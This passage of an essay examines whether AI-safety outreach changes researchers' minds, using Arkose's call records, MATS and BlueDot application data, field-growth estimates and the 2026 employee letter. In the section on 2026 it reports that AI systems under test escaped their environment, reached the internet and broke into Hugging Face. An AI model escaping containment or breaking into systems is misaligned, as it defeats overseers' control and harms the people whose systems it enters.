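*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a more recent before-and-after study, found a larger shift in views at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 gave estimates both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

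| Had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates but changed them by different amounts. The similar starting points are another reason to doubt that familiarity by itself makes people more or less concerned. If machine-learning researchers behaved the same way, outreach would work best with those who hadn't yet heard the case, and trying again with well-informed sceptics would achieve little.

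This audience was far from typical, however. People had chosen to attend an evening talk on extinction, and most already considered it a serious possibility. Only eight were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject, and the ten "experts" were self-described. Even if a quarter of such people usually moved up, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten did, so that result would not be very surprising. There was no control group, and some attendees may have felt awkward telling a speaker, even anonymously, that he hadn't changed their minds. Soares is also one of the paper's two authors.

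Counterarguments may also affect how far people are persuaded. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written and therefore unreliable summary, describes a survey of about 570 people. When the case for AI risk came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. Researchers will probably hear the counterarguments from colleagues anyway, so a rise measured right after a one-sided pitch may not last.

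## Programme records: who answers and who applies

Experiments include only people who agreed to take part, but an organisation that does outreach also learns how many researchers ignore it and whether that share is growing. The fullest public record of this kind comes from Arkose, which Gates founded after the 2022 interviews.

### Arkose's calls

Arkose looked for experienced machine-learning professionals, such as professors, postdocs and industry engineers, and focused on people new to AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held calls with 311 professionals. They introduced catastrophic risks from AI, connected safety research to the person's specialty, and suggested jobs, grants or experts to talk to. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of the professionals had only one.

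In 179 cases, Arkose initiated the call by emailing someone who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. It picked the authors it thought most likely to benefit and emailed 200 to 500 people a week. About 2.3% responded.

Of the people who had a call with Arkose, 52% gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety, most often by one to three months. If the call did nothing for the people who gave no feedback, it sped up involvement for 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to.

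Getting a researcher to start safety work three months sooner than they otherwise would have doesn't count as converting them. Arkose didn't publish how many people were already concerned about safety before their call, so nobody can calculate a conversion rate. The closest figure to a count of converts is the number who reported a "significant trajectory change". Arkose reported in mid-2024 that three of the first 86 people to give feedback had done so, and the number was still three when 115 people had given feedback.

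Arkose also sent people a form six months after the call. Of the first 12 who returned it, five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These are substantial changes for a single conversation, but people with something to report were probably more likely to return the form. When a reader asked about career changes, Arkose said it was being careful with people's privacy, so outsiders can't check most of the long-term results.

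Arkose closed in mid-2025 because it ran out of money. Several funders had told Arkose that it came close to their standard, but gave little feedback on why they turned it down. When asked, Arkose guessed that funders might worry about spoiling, where poor outreach makes senior researchers less interested in AI safety, but stressed that this was only a guess. Funders may equally have thought that AI safety already had enough researchers, a possibility Arkose had raised in an appeal for money. Neither reason implies that researchers had become harder to persuade.

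### How much of the field the invitations reached

Arkose published a weekly range for its invitations but no total. If it kept up that pace for all 78 weeks, it sent between 15,600 and 39,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, so Arkose would have reached between 9% and 24% of them. This assumes that Arkose never skipped a week, wrote only to those 165,226 people, and invited nobody twice. If it invited some people twice, it reached fewer.

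Arkose's 2.3% response rate suggests a smaller total. At that rate, even 15,600 invitations would have brought in about 360 responses, twice the 179 calls that started with an email. Either about half of the people who responded never had a call, or Arkose sent fewer invitations than the weekly range implies. If every response led to a call, about 7,800 invitations would have been enough to produce the 179 calls, which is under 5% of UCL's authors.

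UCL's list is also probably incomplete. The team built it from 43,325 papers posted in four arXiv categories between January 2020 and February 2024. The Prompt Index's *The ChatGPT Effect on AI Research Networks*, a summary of a study of arXiv, gives about 49,000 papers for 2021 to 2023 in just one of those categories. Including the missing authors would make Arkose's share of the field even smaller.

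Arkose's invitations could have reached a much larger share of researchers at the leading conferences. AI Impacts had 19,874 addresses on its 2024 list of recent authors at six top venues. In a group of that size, 7,800 invitations would reach 39% of people, and 15,600 would reach 78%. These shares are overestimates, because Arkose could draw on several years of authors, a larger pool than this list. But it wrote to the best prospects first, and after about a year it was already contacting people it felt less sure of. Arkose may therefore have invited most of the researchers it considered promising at these conferences, while never writing to the large majority of people who post AI papers.

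We also can't count the 97.7% who didn't respond to Arkose as people who considered the argument and rejected it, because many of them may have deleted the email unread. Few of the researchers UCL wrote to even started its survey, which required no appointment and no conversation about catastrophe. All 311 calls reached about 0.2% of UCL's authors.

### Whether replies fell over time

If outreach is running out of researchers who are easy to persuade, replies should fall among the people it has approached most. At Arkose, the response rate to cold emails fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Victoria Brook took over from Gates in mid-2024. If each of them sent 200 emails a week for two months, a drop that large would be unlikely to be chance. Calls also became less frequent. Gates held 153 in about seven months, or 22 a month, and the remaining 158 or so took another year, at about 13 a month.

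Arkose offered two explanations. First, it had ranked its leads in late 2023 and started at the top, so Brook was writing to people who had always seemed less likely to be interested. Second, Brook worked on British time while Gates had been on the American west coast, so researchers in the United States could book calls with Brook only in the morning.

The explanation about leads is similar to depletion, but reply rates fall as you work down a ranked list even if nobody on it ever converts. People who ignored the first email drop off the list along with those who replied. In that case, the decline means that Arkose ranked its leads well, and a new list of equally good leads should bring the rate back up. If Arkose had instead used up most of the receptive researchers in the field, a new list would do no better than the bottom of the old one.

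Arkose did plan to find new leads, but the overall rate of 2.3% is consistent with either a slight recovery or none. If Arkose sent about the same number of emails every week, Brook's average over her whole year must have been about 2.0%, up slightly from 1.7%. But if Gates and Brook sent equal numbers in total, the overall rate would be 2.3% even without a recovery.

The sender may also have mattered. Gates had been a Stanford postdoc, while Brook came from medicine and neuroscience, and a professor deciding whether to answer a stranger might look that up. Researchers may also have been answering fewer unsolicited emails in general, which could explain part of Arkose's decline. The response rate to AI Impacts' survey fell between 2023 and 2024, even though the survey was not an attempt to persuade anyone.

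The people who did agree to a call seem to have found it about as useful as before. Of those who gave feedback, 79% said that a call with Gates had sped them up, and 76% said the same of a call with Brook. Only 38 people had rated Brook's calls, though, so the true figure for Brook could be from about 60% to 90%.

The 2022 interviews are a poor baseline because those invitations offered money and didn't mention safety. The evidence that replies fell is therefore a single comparison from one organisation, which changed directors at the same time. The fall is consistent with the most promising people at the top conferences running out, at least on Arkose's list, but it provides very little evidence about everybody else.

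### Applications to training programmes

Arkose had to seek people out, whereas other programmes wait for people to apply and have had more applicants almost every year. The best documented is MATS, a research fellowship that pairs people with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its summer 2026 programme lasts about 12 weeks. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts completed applications for five consecutive MATS programmes.

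| Programme | Completed applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

MATS has added places, but applications have grown much faster. It accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, when anyone could apply for the first time. For summer 2023, Longterm Wiki, which compiles figures from other sources, lists 461 applicants and a 15% acceptance rate. In summer 2025, MATS accepted about 7% of people who finished an application. In summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7%.

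Some of the latest rise may come from changes to the application form. MATS shortened it for the summer 2026 programme, and most people could finish it in an hour or two (MATS, 2026). In 2025, MATS accepted about 7% of those who finished the form but only 4.3% of those who started it, which implies that roughly 2,400 people started. If all of them had finished the longer form, MATS would have received more applications in 2025 than in 2026.

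MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to an earlier programme. There were still 1,633 first-timers, 12% more than the total number of people who finished an application the previous summer. So the number of first-time applicants grew, but perhaps by much less than 52%.

Most applicants are early in their careers. In winter 2025–26, 71% had a bachelor's or master's degree as their highest qualification and 28% were at doctoral level, up from 20% in summer 2024. The number of doctoral-level applicants rose from about 240 to about 360 over that year and a half. For summer 2026, MATS reports a doctoral share of only 8% and comments that the pool is slowly becoming less formally qualified. But its education figures for that summer add up to only 75%, so MATS may not have recorded the level of many applicants.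 Over the previous four programmes, the trend was towards more doctoral applicants.

BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, teaches far more people. Its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants. Its *About us* page lists 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. It isn't clear whether the 2023 and 2024 figures are yearly or running totals, but either way at least 5,000 people took a course after 2024.

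These are numbers of people taught, which depend on how many places BlueDot can pay for. It raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and began running courses every month. A course that used to turn people away could double in size without any more people wanting to take it. Acceptance rates over the same years would help to distinguish growth in demand from growth in places, but BlueDot's account of its history doesn't include them.

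AI companies have started fellowships too. Anthropic's began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people working on safety research. By September 2026, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), it had five tracks, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems. Applicants needed strong Python skills and an interest in reducing catastrophic risk, but no doctorate, publications or machine-learning experience. Even if Anthropic published its application numbers, they would now include many people who mainly want to make AI systems run faster.

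### How fast the safety field is growing

Applications show how many people want to work in AI safety, but not how many find work there. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 490 on governance and other non-technical work. The same writer's estimate for 2022 was about 400 across both groups, so the field nearly tripled in three years.

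The 2025 figure is probably too low. It adds up staff at known organisations, and commenters pointed out that it missed Chinese groups and undercounted at least one American university centre. In the comments on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the writer also suspected that safety work had grown faster in universities than at new organisations. Data from a public tracker support this, since only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers collected for it had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder that it followed. Many of the others presumably come from researchers who do some safety work in an ordinary university job, so a count of safety organisations' staff would miss them.

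More recent estimates are higher but rougher. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* puts the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan, who runs BlueDot Impact, spoke of "something like two to three thousand people" working full-time on making AI go well. Erwan was giving a round number in a podcast and may have had a wider group in mind, so his figure is not good evidence that the field doubled between 2025 and 2026.

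Machine learning has been growing just as quickly. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds 194 authors of AI papers in 2000 and nearly 54,000 in 2019, an average increase of 34% a year. For more recent years, paper counts have to stand in for author counts. The Prompt Index gives 14,805 papers in arXiv's main AI category in 2022 and 44,832 in 2025, three times as many. The safety field grew 2.8 times over the same years.

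On these figures, people were entering AI safety only about fast enough to keep its share of the whole field steady. Safety may have done somewhat better than this comparison suggests, because AI tools now help each researcher write more papers, so the number of authors has probably grown more slowly than the number of papers. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, uses a very broad definition of safety research and finds that it was growing fast but still made up a small fraction of all AI research.

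The safety field can't have removed many people from the pool, because it gained only about 700 between 2022 and 2025. Even if all of them had been machine-learning researchers converted by outreach, which is certainly false, they would be 0.4% of UCL's authors. Still, only a small minority may ever have been willing to change jobs. If that minority were 1% of UCL's authors, or about 1,650 people, 700 would be more than two-fifths of it. But removing 700 people would leave nearly all of the field in the pool for milder changes, such as agreeing that the risk is serious or giving some time to a safety project.

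### Why more applications need not mean more converts

Applications to MATS rose by 87% between summer 2024 and summer 2026. In the two years to 2025, the number of papers in arXiv's main AI category rose by 105%. If the number of people trained in machine learning grew at a similar rate, applications would have risen this much even if the share of those people interested in safety had stayed the same or fallen slightly.

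The programmes have also become better career moves. MATS paid its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and advertised the programme on an academic mailing list. For winter 2027 it raised the stipend to $19,200, with free housing and food, and it tells applicants that 75% of its earlier alumni now work in the field. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that between a quarter and a half of Anthropic's earlier fellows got full-time job offers there. The $3,850 a week comes to about $65,000 over four months, which could attract someone who had never worried about AI.

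In an online argument about MATS, one critic claimed that half of its fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk, and another pointed out that it now leads to some of the best-paid research jobs in the world. MATS's side rejected the claim about the fellows, but agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about research ability, and welcomed this. If MATS is right about what its mentors want, Ines's colleague who studies neural networks because he finds them beautiful would be a strong applicant. Growth in the number of fellows would then show that more people are doing safety research, but not how many of them think the danger is serious.

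Applicants who are worried about AI were usually worried before they applied, and MATS tries to select for this. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, a MATS paper, describes how the summer 2026 form asked applicants how long they had been engaged with AI safety and had them rank risks from AI, which MATS compared with its own ranking. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the programme, says it emphasises "acceleration over conversion" because producing a researcher takes a long time, many drop out, and it often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. MATS therefore gets the most out of people who are already persuaded.

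Many more people apply than there are places. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by a founder of a safety organisation, reports that applications for MATS fellowships were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of researchers working in the field grew by a factor of 1.25. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists* notes that adverts for research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants. Rejected applicants often try again elsewhere, so the same person can be counted by several programmes and in several years.

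Applications can rise even if most of the easily persuaded established researchers have already been won over, because new people keep entering the field. A student who arrives at university after ChatGPT may hear about AI risk from friends or a podcast and apply to MATS before joining the group Arkose was emailing. Applications for summer 2026 closed in January of that year, so the record number of applicants had decided to apply before most of the year's widely reported AI incidents.

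## Public conduct: letters, resignations and the events of 2026

The best-known researchers to change their minds about AI risk did so after watching AI systems improve, not after a call or a course. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began warning that AI could escape human control, while LeCun continued to dismiss the idea. All three already knew the argument, and Bengio and LeCun had debated it online with Stuart Russell in 2019.

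### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He changed his mind partly because GPT-4 held far more knowledge than any one person, in far fewer connections than a human brain has. This made him suspect that digital systems have a better way of learning. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it almost at once, whereas people have to explain things to each other.

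He hadn't started out as a sceptic, though. In 2015 he told the New Yorker that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, but that he expected no such AI before 2070. He mainly changed his mind about the date. Bengio also revised his dates, telling a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years.

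So events can persuade people whom years of argument have not. In this case, a working product weakened the objection Gates had heard most often in 2022, that progress wasn't leading to advanced AI. But few other researchers seem to have changed their minds as the two men did. When AI Impacts surveyed the field that autumn, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%.

Both men also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed too. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not. The statement made the worry more respectable, but signing it didn't mean that someone had changed their mind. Altman, for example, had written in 2015,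 before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* mentions two models, while NDTV describes hundreds of agents working together. The accounts are compatible because a company can run many copies of one model at once.

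On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The signatories warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing this down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The number of signatories reached 1,224 within about a day, and the programmer Willison later gave it as 1,324.

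On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects statements from current and former employees who backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

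In an October letter, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. They wanted developers to cut models off from outside networks during tests, let independent observers supervise the tests, and report serious incidents to a register. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian report, quotes a University of Toronto professor as saying that models breaking out of their test environments directly prompted the letter.

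Company leaders and employees kept up their public pressure until the end of the year. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, reports that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity, in the same week that Anthropic sold shares to the public. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay in early December that called for the industry to pace frontier development and listed five things he thought an AI law should contain.

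### How many employees signed

The letter has more than a thousand signatures, from companies with tens of thousands of employees. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the evening of the launch with each company's employee count on LinkedIn. The last column below adds the more generous assumption that only a third of the staff are researchers and that only they signed.

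| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff | Share on the generous assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 6% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 13% |

The final column is too high because recruiters and account executives also signed the letter. The Google figures are also unreliable because some signatories work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while LinkedIn's total seems to cover only DeepMind. Even on the generous assumption, most researchers at all three companies had not signed by that evening.

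Staff who didn't sign the letter may still have agreed with it. Some may not have heard of it in time or may never sign petitions, and others may have wanted a stronger text. Zvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and the signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders. A small share of staff can therefore include a large share of those who decide what a company does.

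It is harder to say how many signatories already worked on safety. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the public list from launch day, when 867 people had signed by name and 267 anonymously. Between 30 and 40 of the named signatories, or about 4%, give a job title that mentions safety, alignment or something similar. The true share must be well above that, since most people list only their employer or a general title such as "Member of Technical Staff". Jan Leike, one of the best-known alignment researchers, appears only as "Anthropic". Xerxes Dotiwalla appears as "Google", but he writes in his comment that he dedicated his career to AGI safety and alignment.

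Still, people outside the safety teams also signed the letter, including Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, and others who work on reinforcement learning, training infrastructure and hardware. People doing safety outreach have most wanted to persuade staff in roles like these, so it matters whether these signatories had recently changed their minds.

### Why they might have signed

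Like Hinton, some signatories had changed their minds about how fast AI would improve. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had evaluated AI capabilities for three years, called the recent pace a shock. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving much faster than he had expected even a year earlier, and that he was quite scared. Neither Rahtz nor Kaufmann says whether he used to think catastrophe unlikely.

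The break-in seems to have persuaded fewer people than one might expect. Of the 70 people who left a comment on the list, only one, a data engineer at Meta, mentions it. Far more write about the pace of progress or the race between companies. Some may have commented before the news came out, and commenters may have thought about the subject for longer than people who only signed. But if the break-in had converted hundreds of employees in a week, more of them would probably have mentioned it.

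The new signatures from Meta don't necessarily come from converts either. Meta's leaders didn't sign the 2023 statement, whereas 62 of its employees, including its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed in 2026. But Zhao worked at OpenAI until 2025, and LeCun has left Meta, so the new signatures could reflect changes in staff rather than changes of mind.

Alternatively, people who were already worried may have felt freer to say so. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants. Opponents of the governments had hidden their views, so each underestimated how many others there were. Every person who spoke up made it safer for the next. Granovetter's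 threshold models describe a similar cascade, but Kuran's account requires that people hold the opinion before they express it.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers at the AI companies soften their language in the press but express fear in private. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before moving to Anthropic, said that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Several signatories of the letter wanted to show colleagues how many of them agreed. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

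Enough researchers were already privately concerned to fill the list without any converts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at least 38% of the researchers gave extinction or something similar a 10% chance or more. If only a fifth of the 26,259 employees in the table do research, and they resemble the survey's respondents, about 2,000 of them would have held that view before the letter was written. That is nearly twice the number of signatures in the table. The companies' researchers may differ from AI Impacts' respondents, but the organisers would have needed converts only if those researchers were much less concerned.

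Speaking out has probably become easier too. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies for a right to warn the public about risks. According to The Hill, six of them stayed anonymous, and the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. Nearly half were therefore anonymous, compared with 24% of those who signed the 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". But the earlier signatories were criticising their employers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 letter, so their employees needed little courage to sign it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI even helped shape the letter's wording.

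Social pressure might even have added signatures. At Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, an employee without strong views might have signed to fit in. That could account for some of the gap between Anthropic's 9.8% and Google DeepMind's 1.9%, although people who worry about AI are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic. Social pressure can't easily explain the 267 anonymous signatures, because managers wouldn't know who had signed.

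Preference falsification also explains less about the people who backed Coxon than the headlines suggested. Hubinger had published research on how AI systems could come to deceive their developers, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said that preventing such a catastrophe had been his day job. Neither had hidden his concern, although Zeteo describes employees who seemed to have kept quiet about dangers they had long known. At least three of Coxon's supporters (Hubinger, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI and Drake Thomas of Anthropic) had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name in July, as had Coxon. By September some of them were willing to use much blunter language, which the public noticed, but their concern wasn't new.

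Coxon also does not seem to be a recent convert. reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He already thought the danger was serious, but he changed his mind about how to respond to it. His decision to leave is still valuable to anyone who wants researchers to change their work.

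Finally, people could sign because they liked the policy, whatever they thought about extinction. Zvi, who supports the letter, praises the organisers for not spelling out the full danger, so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of it. Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, thinks they softened the letter too much. He points out that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of tests today or machines that replace humanity later. The Decoder also reports that the signatories disagree.

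Their comments support this. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one governments improvised in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that a badly designed slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the security capabilities of the best models, but feared that even moderately good ones could attack hospitals. Some of these people may also be safety-concerned, but their signatures don't establish it.

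The October letter is even easier to sign for other reasons. A computer-security specialist who considers extinction a fantasy could still want companies to isolate dangerous software while they test it. The 400 scientists, who may not all be machine-learning researchers, equal only about 0.24% of the 165,226 authors on UCL's list.

### How to tell these explanations apart

A researcher could distinguish these explanations by comparing what the same people say anonymously and in public, before and after an event. If the break-in changed minds, people who used to give low risk estimates should have given higher ones anonymously soon after July 2026. If it only made worried people feel freer to speak, more of them should have spoken in public while their anonymous estimates stayed about the same. If people signed because they supported the policy, many signatories should still give low risk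 estimates, and fewer of them should be willing to sign a version of the letter that mentions extinction. Organisers could test this by showing each version to a random half of a company's staff.

A list experiment could measure how many people hide their views. Participants get a list of statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. A randomly chosen half get one extra statement, such as "AI could plausibly kill everyone." Suppose people agree with 2.0 statements on average without the extra one and 2.4 with it. Then about 40% agree with the extra statement, though nobody has had to admit it. If only 20% of a similar group say they agree under their own names, about half of those who hold the view are hiding it.

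Nobody appears to have done either. The polls from late 2026 are too small and don't follow the same people over time. The existing evidence fits preference falsification and support for the policy better than it fits many people changing their minds, because most of those who explained themselves either had voiced concern before or gave reasons that don't depend on extinction. But people who had voiced concern before are also the most likely to explain themselves in public, and someone whose estimate of the risk rose from 1% to 10% in August might have told nobody.

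### Whether any event could persuade LeCun

LeCun responded to the same events by repeating that the fears are misplaced. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he also called Amodei "deluded". LeCun didn't sign the October letter, and he described the incidents behind it as engineering failures that are not evidence of an existential threat.

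This follows from views LeCun has argued for over many years. He thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because they don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly. He also thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will design later systems to pursue safe goals, much as they learned to build reliable jet engines. On this view, a language model that breaks out of a test is a faulty product of a technology that will be replaced. LeCun now runs AMI Labs, which is developing a different kind of AI, so he has a commercial interest in this being true. But he held these opinions long before he founded the company, and the companies that warn about their own models have commercial interests too.

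The same incident can reasonably affect people very differently. Suppose that a break-in like July's is three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in a world that isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% should now put it at 25%, while someone at 0.1% should move only to 0.3%. A person who expects language models to misbehave in either world has no reason to move. Events should therefore do most to alarm people who already took the risk fairly seriously. For example, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has believed in the danger for many years, now sees a meaningful risk of losing control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

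An event would probably have to contradict one of LeCun's predictions to change his mind. For example, a system built on the principles he recommends might resist its operators, or incidents might keep happening at several companies after their engineers had tried hard to fix the cause. Another break-in that engineers contain within days would fit what he already expects. The opinions of respected peers don't seem to be enough either, since he kept his view after the two researchers who shared his Turing Award changed theirs in 2023.

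Most unconcerned researchers have much less at stake in the question than LeCun, because they have no company that depends on the answer and no public record to defend. The incidents of 2026 may have persuaded some of the researchers who had asked Gates for real examples, but nobody has published a follow-up.

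## What further outreach could be expected to yield

Arkose published how many people it spoke to, how it found them and what the work cost. Funders deciding whether to pay for more outreach can use these figures to estimate roughly how many researchers it would win over and what each would cost.

### An estimate from Arkose's calls

Arkose held 179 calls with people it found by cold email. If it sent between 15,600 and 39,000 invitations to get them, every 10,000 invitations led to between 46 and 115 calls. According to the feedback Arkose collected, the calls sped up involvement in AI safety for between 41% and 78% of people, depending on whether the calls had any effect on those who gave no feedback. Every 10,000 invitations therefore sped up involvement for an estimated 19 (41% of 46) to 90 people (78% of 115).

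The true number could lie outside this range. Judging by its 2.3% response rate, Arkose may have sent only about 7,800 invitations, which would double the highest estimate to about 180. But the feedback also covers people whom others in AI safety had referred to Arkose. If they were keener than the people Arkose had emailed, even the lowest estimate could be too high.

Many of these people gained little time. The range they most often gave has a midpoint of two months. If that was the typical gain, and everyone went on to work full-time on safety, 10,000 invitations brought forward between three and 15 years of work in total. Only three of the first 115 people to give feedback reported a "significant trajectory change", meaning that they couldn't say how many months the call had saved them. At that rate, 10,000 invitations would produce at most about three such people, and possibly none.

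When Arkose appealed for more money, it put its running costs at about $25,000 a month and expected to hold 300 calls a year, at about $1,000 each. But in its last year it held about 158 calls, which would be about $1,900 each on the same budget. It had also received $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in mid-2023. If Arkose spent all of this, its 311 calls cost about $2,200 each, though the money also paid for a public website and for setting up the organisation.

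| Basis | Cost per call | Cost per person sped up | Cost per significant trajectory change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkose's forecast of 300 calls a year | $1,000 | $1,300–2,500 | $40,000–70,000 |
| Same budget, last year's number of calls | $1,900 | $2,400–4,700 | $70,000–140,000 |
| The whole grant, divided by all calls | $2,200 | $2,800–5,400 | $80,000–160,000 |

The lower figure in each range applies if the calls helped people who gave no feedback as much as those who did, and the higher figure applies if the calls didn't help them at all. Even $5,400 is much less than the $15,000 stipend that MATS paid each fellow in summer 2026. The costs in the last column are closer to a researcher's yearly salary, and they are based on only three people, so the true cost could easily be half or twice as much.

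If depletion halves the yield, 10,000 invitations would speed up between 9 and 45 people. The effect on cost depends on whether fewer researchers reply or fewer act on the call. If half as many reply, an organisation can send twice as many invitations, which costs little until it runs out of names. But if just as many take a call and half as many act on it, each success costs twice as much, or $2,600 to $4,900 even at $1,000 a call. Replies to Arkose fell while its calls seemed to remain about as useful, so its problem was the cheaper one to fix, provided it could find new names.

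These figures are averages, and they include the researchers Arkose had ranked as most promising and emailed first. Further down the list, the response rate was 1.7%, compared with 2.3% overall. If Arkose had continued down the list, the next 10,000 invitations would have led to roughly a quarter fewer calls than the average suggests. A new organisation with a fresh list could start with the most promising researchers again, including people who have entered the field since 2023, and might beat the average.

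Growth could also have lowered the marginal cost of a call, as long as enough researchers wanted to talk. Arkose's calls in its last year took only about 100 hours of conversation, so time on calls can't have been its main expense. It thought a full-time caller could hold up to 800 calls a year.

### Why the estimate is not a count of converts

Someone who says a call sped up their involvement in AI safety may have worried about AI for years and only needed to know where to apply. They are also predicting what they will do, usually minutes after a pleasant conversation. Arkose introduced some people to an expert after their call. Of the 14 who later gave feedback on the introduction, nine had spoken to the expert within six weeks, and five hadn't yet done so, though it was one of the easiest steps available.

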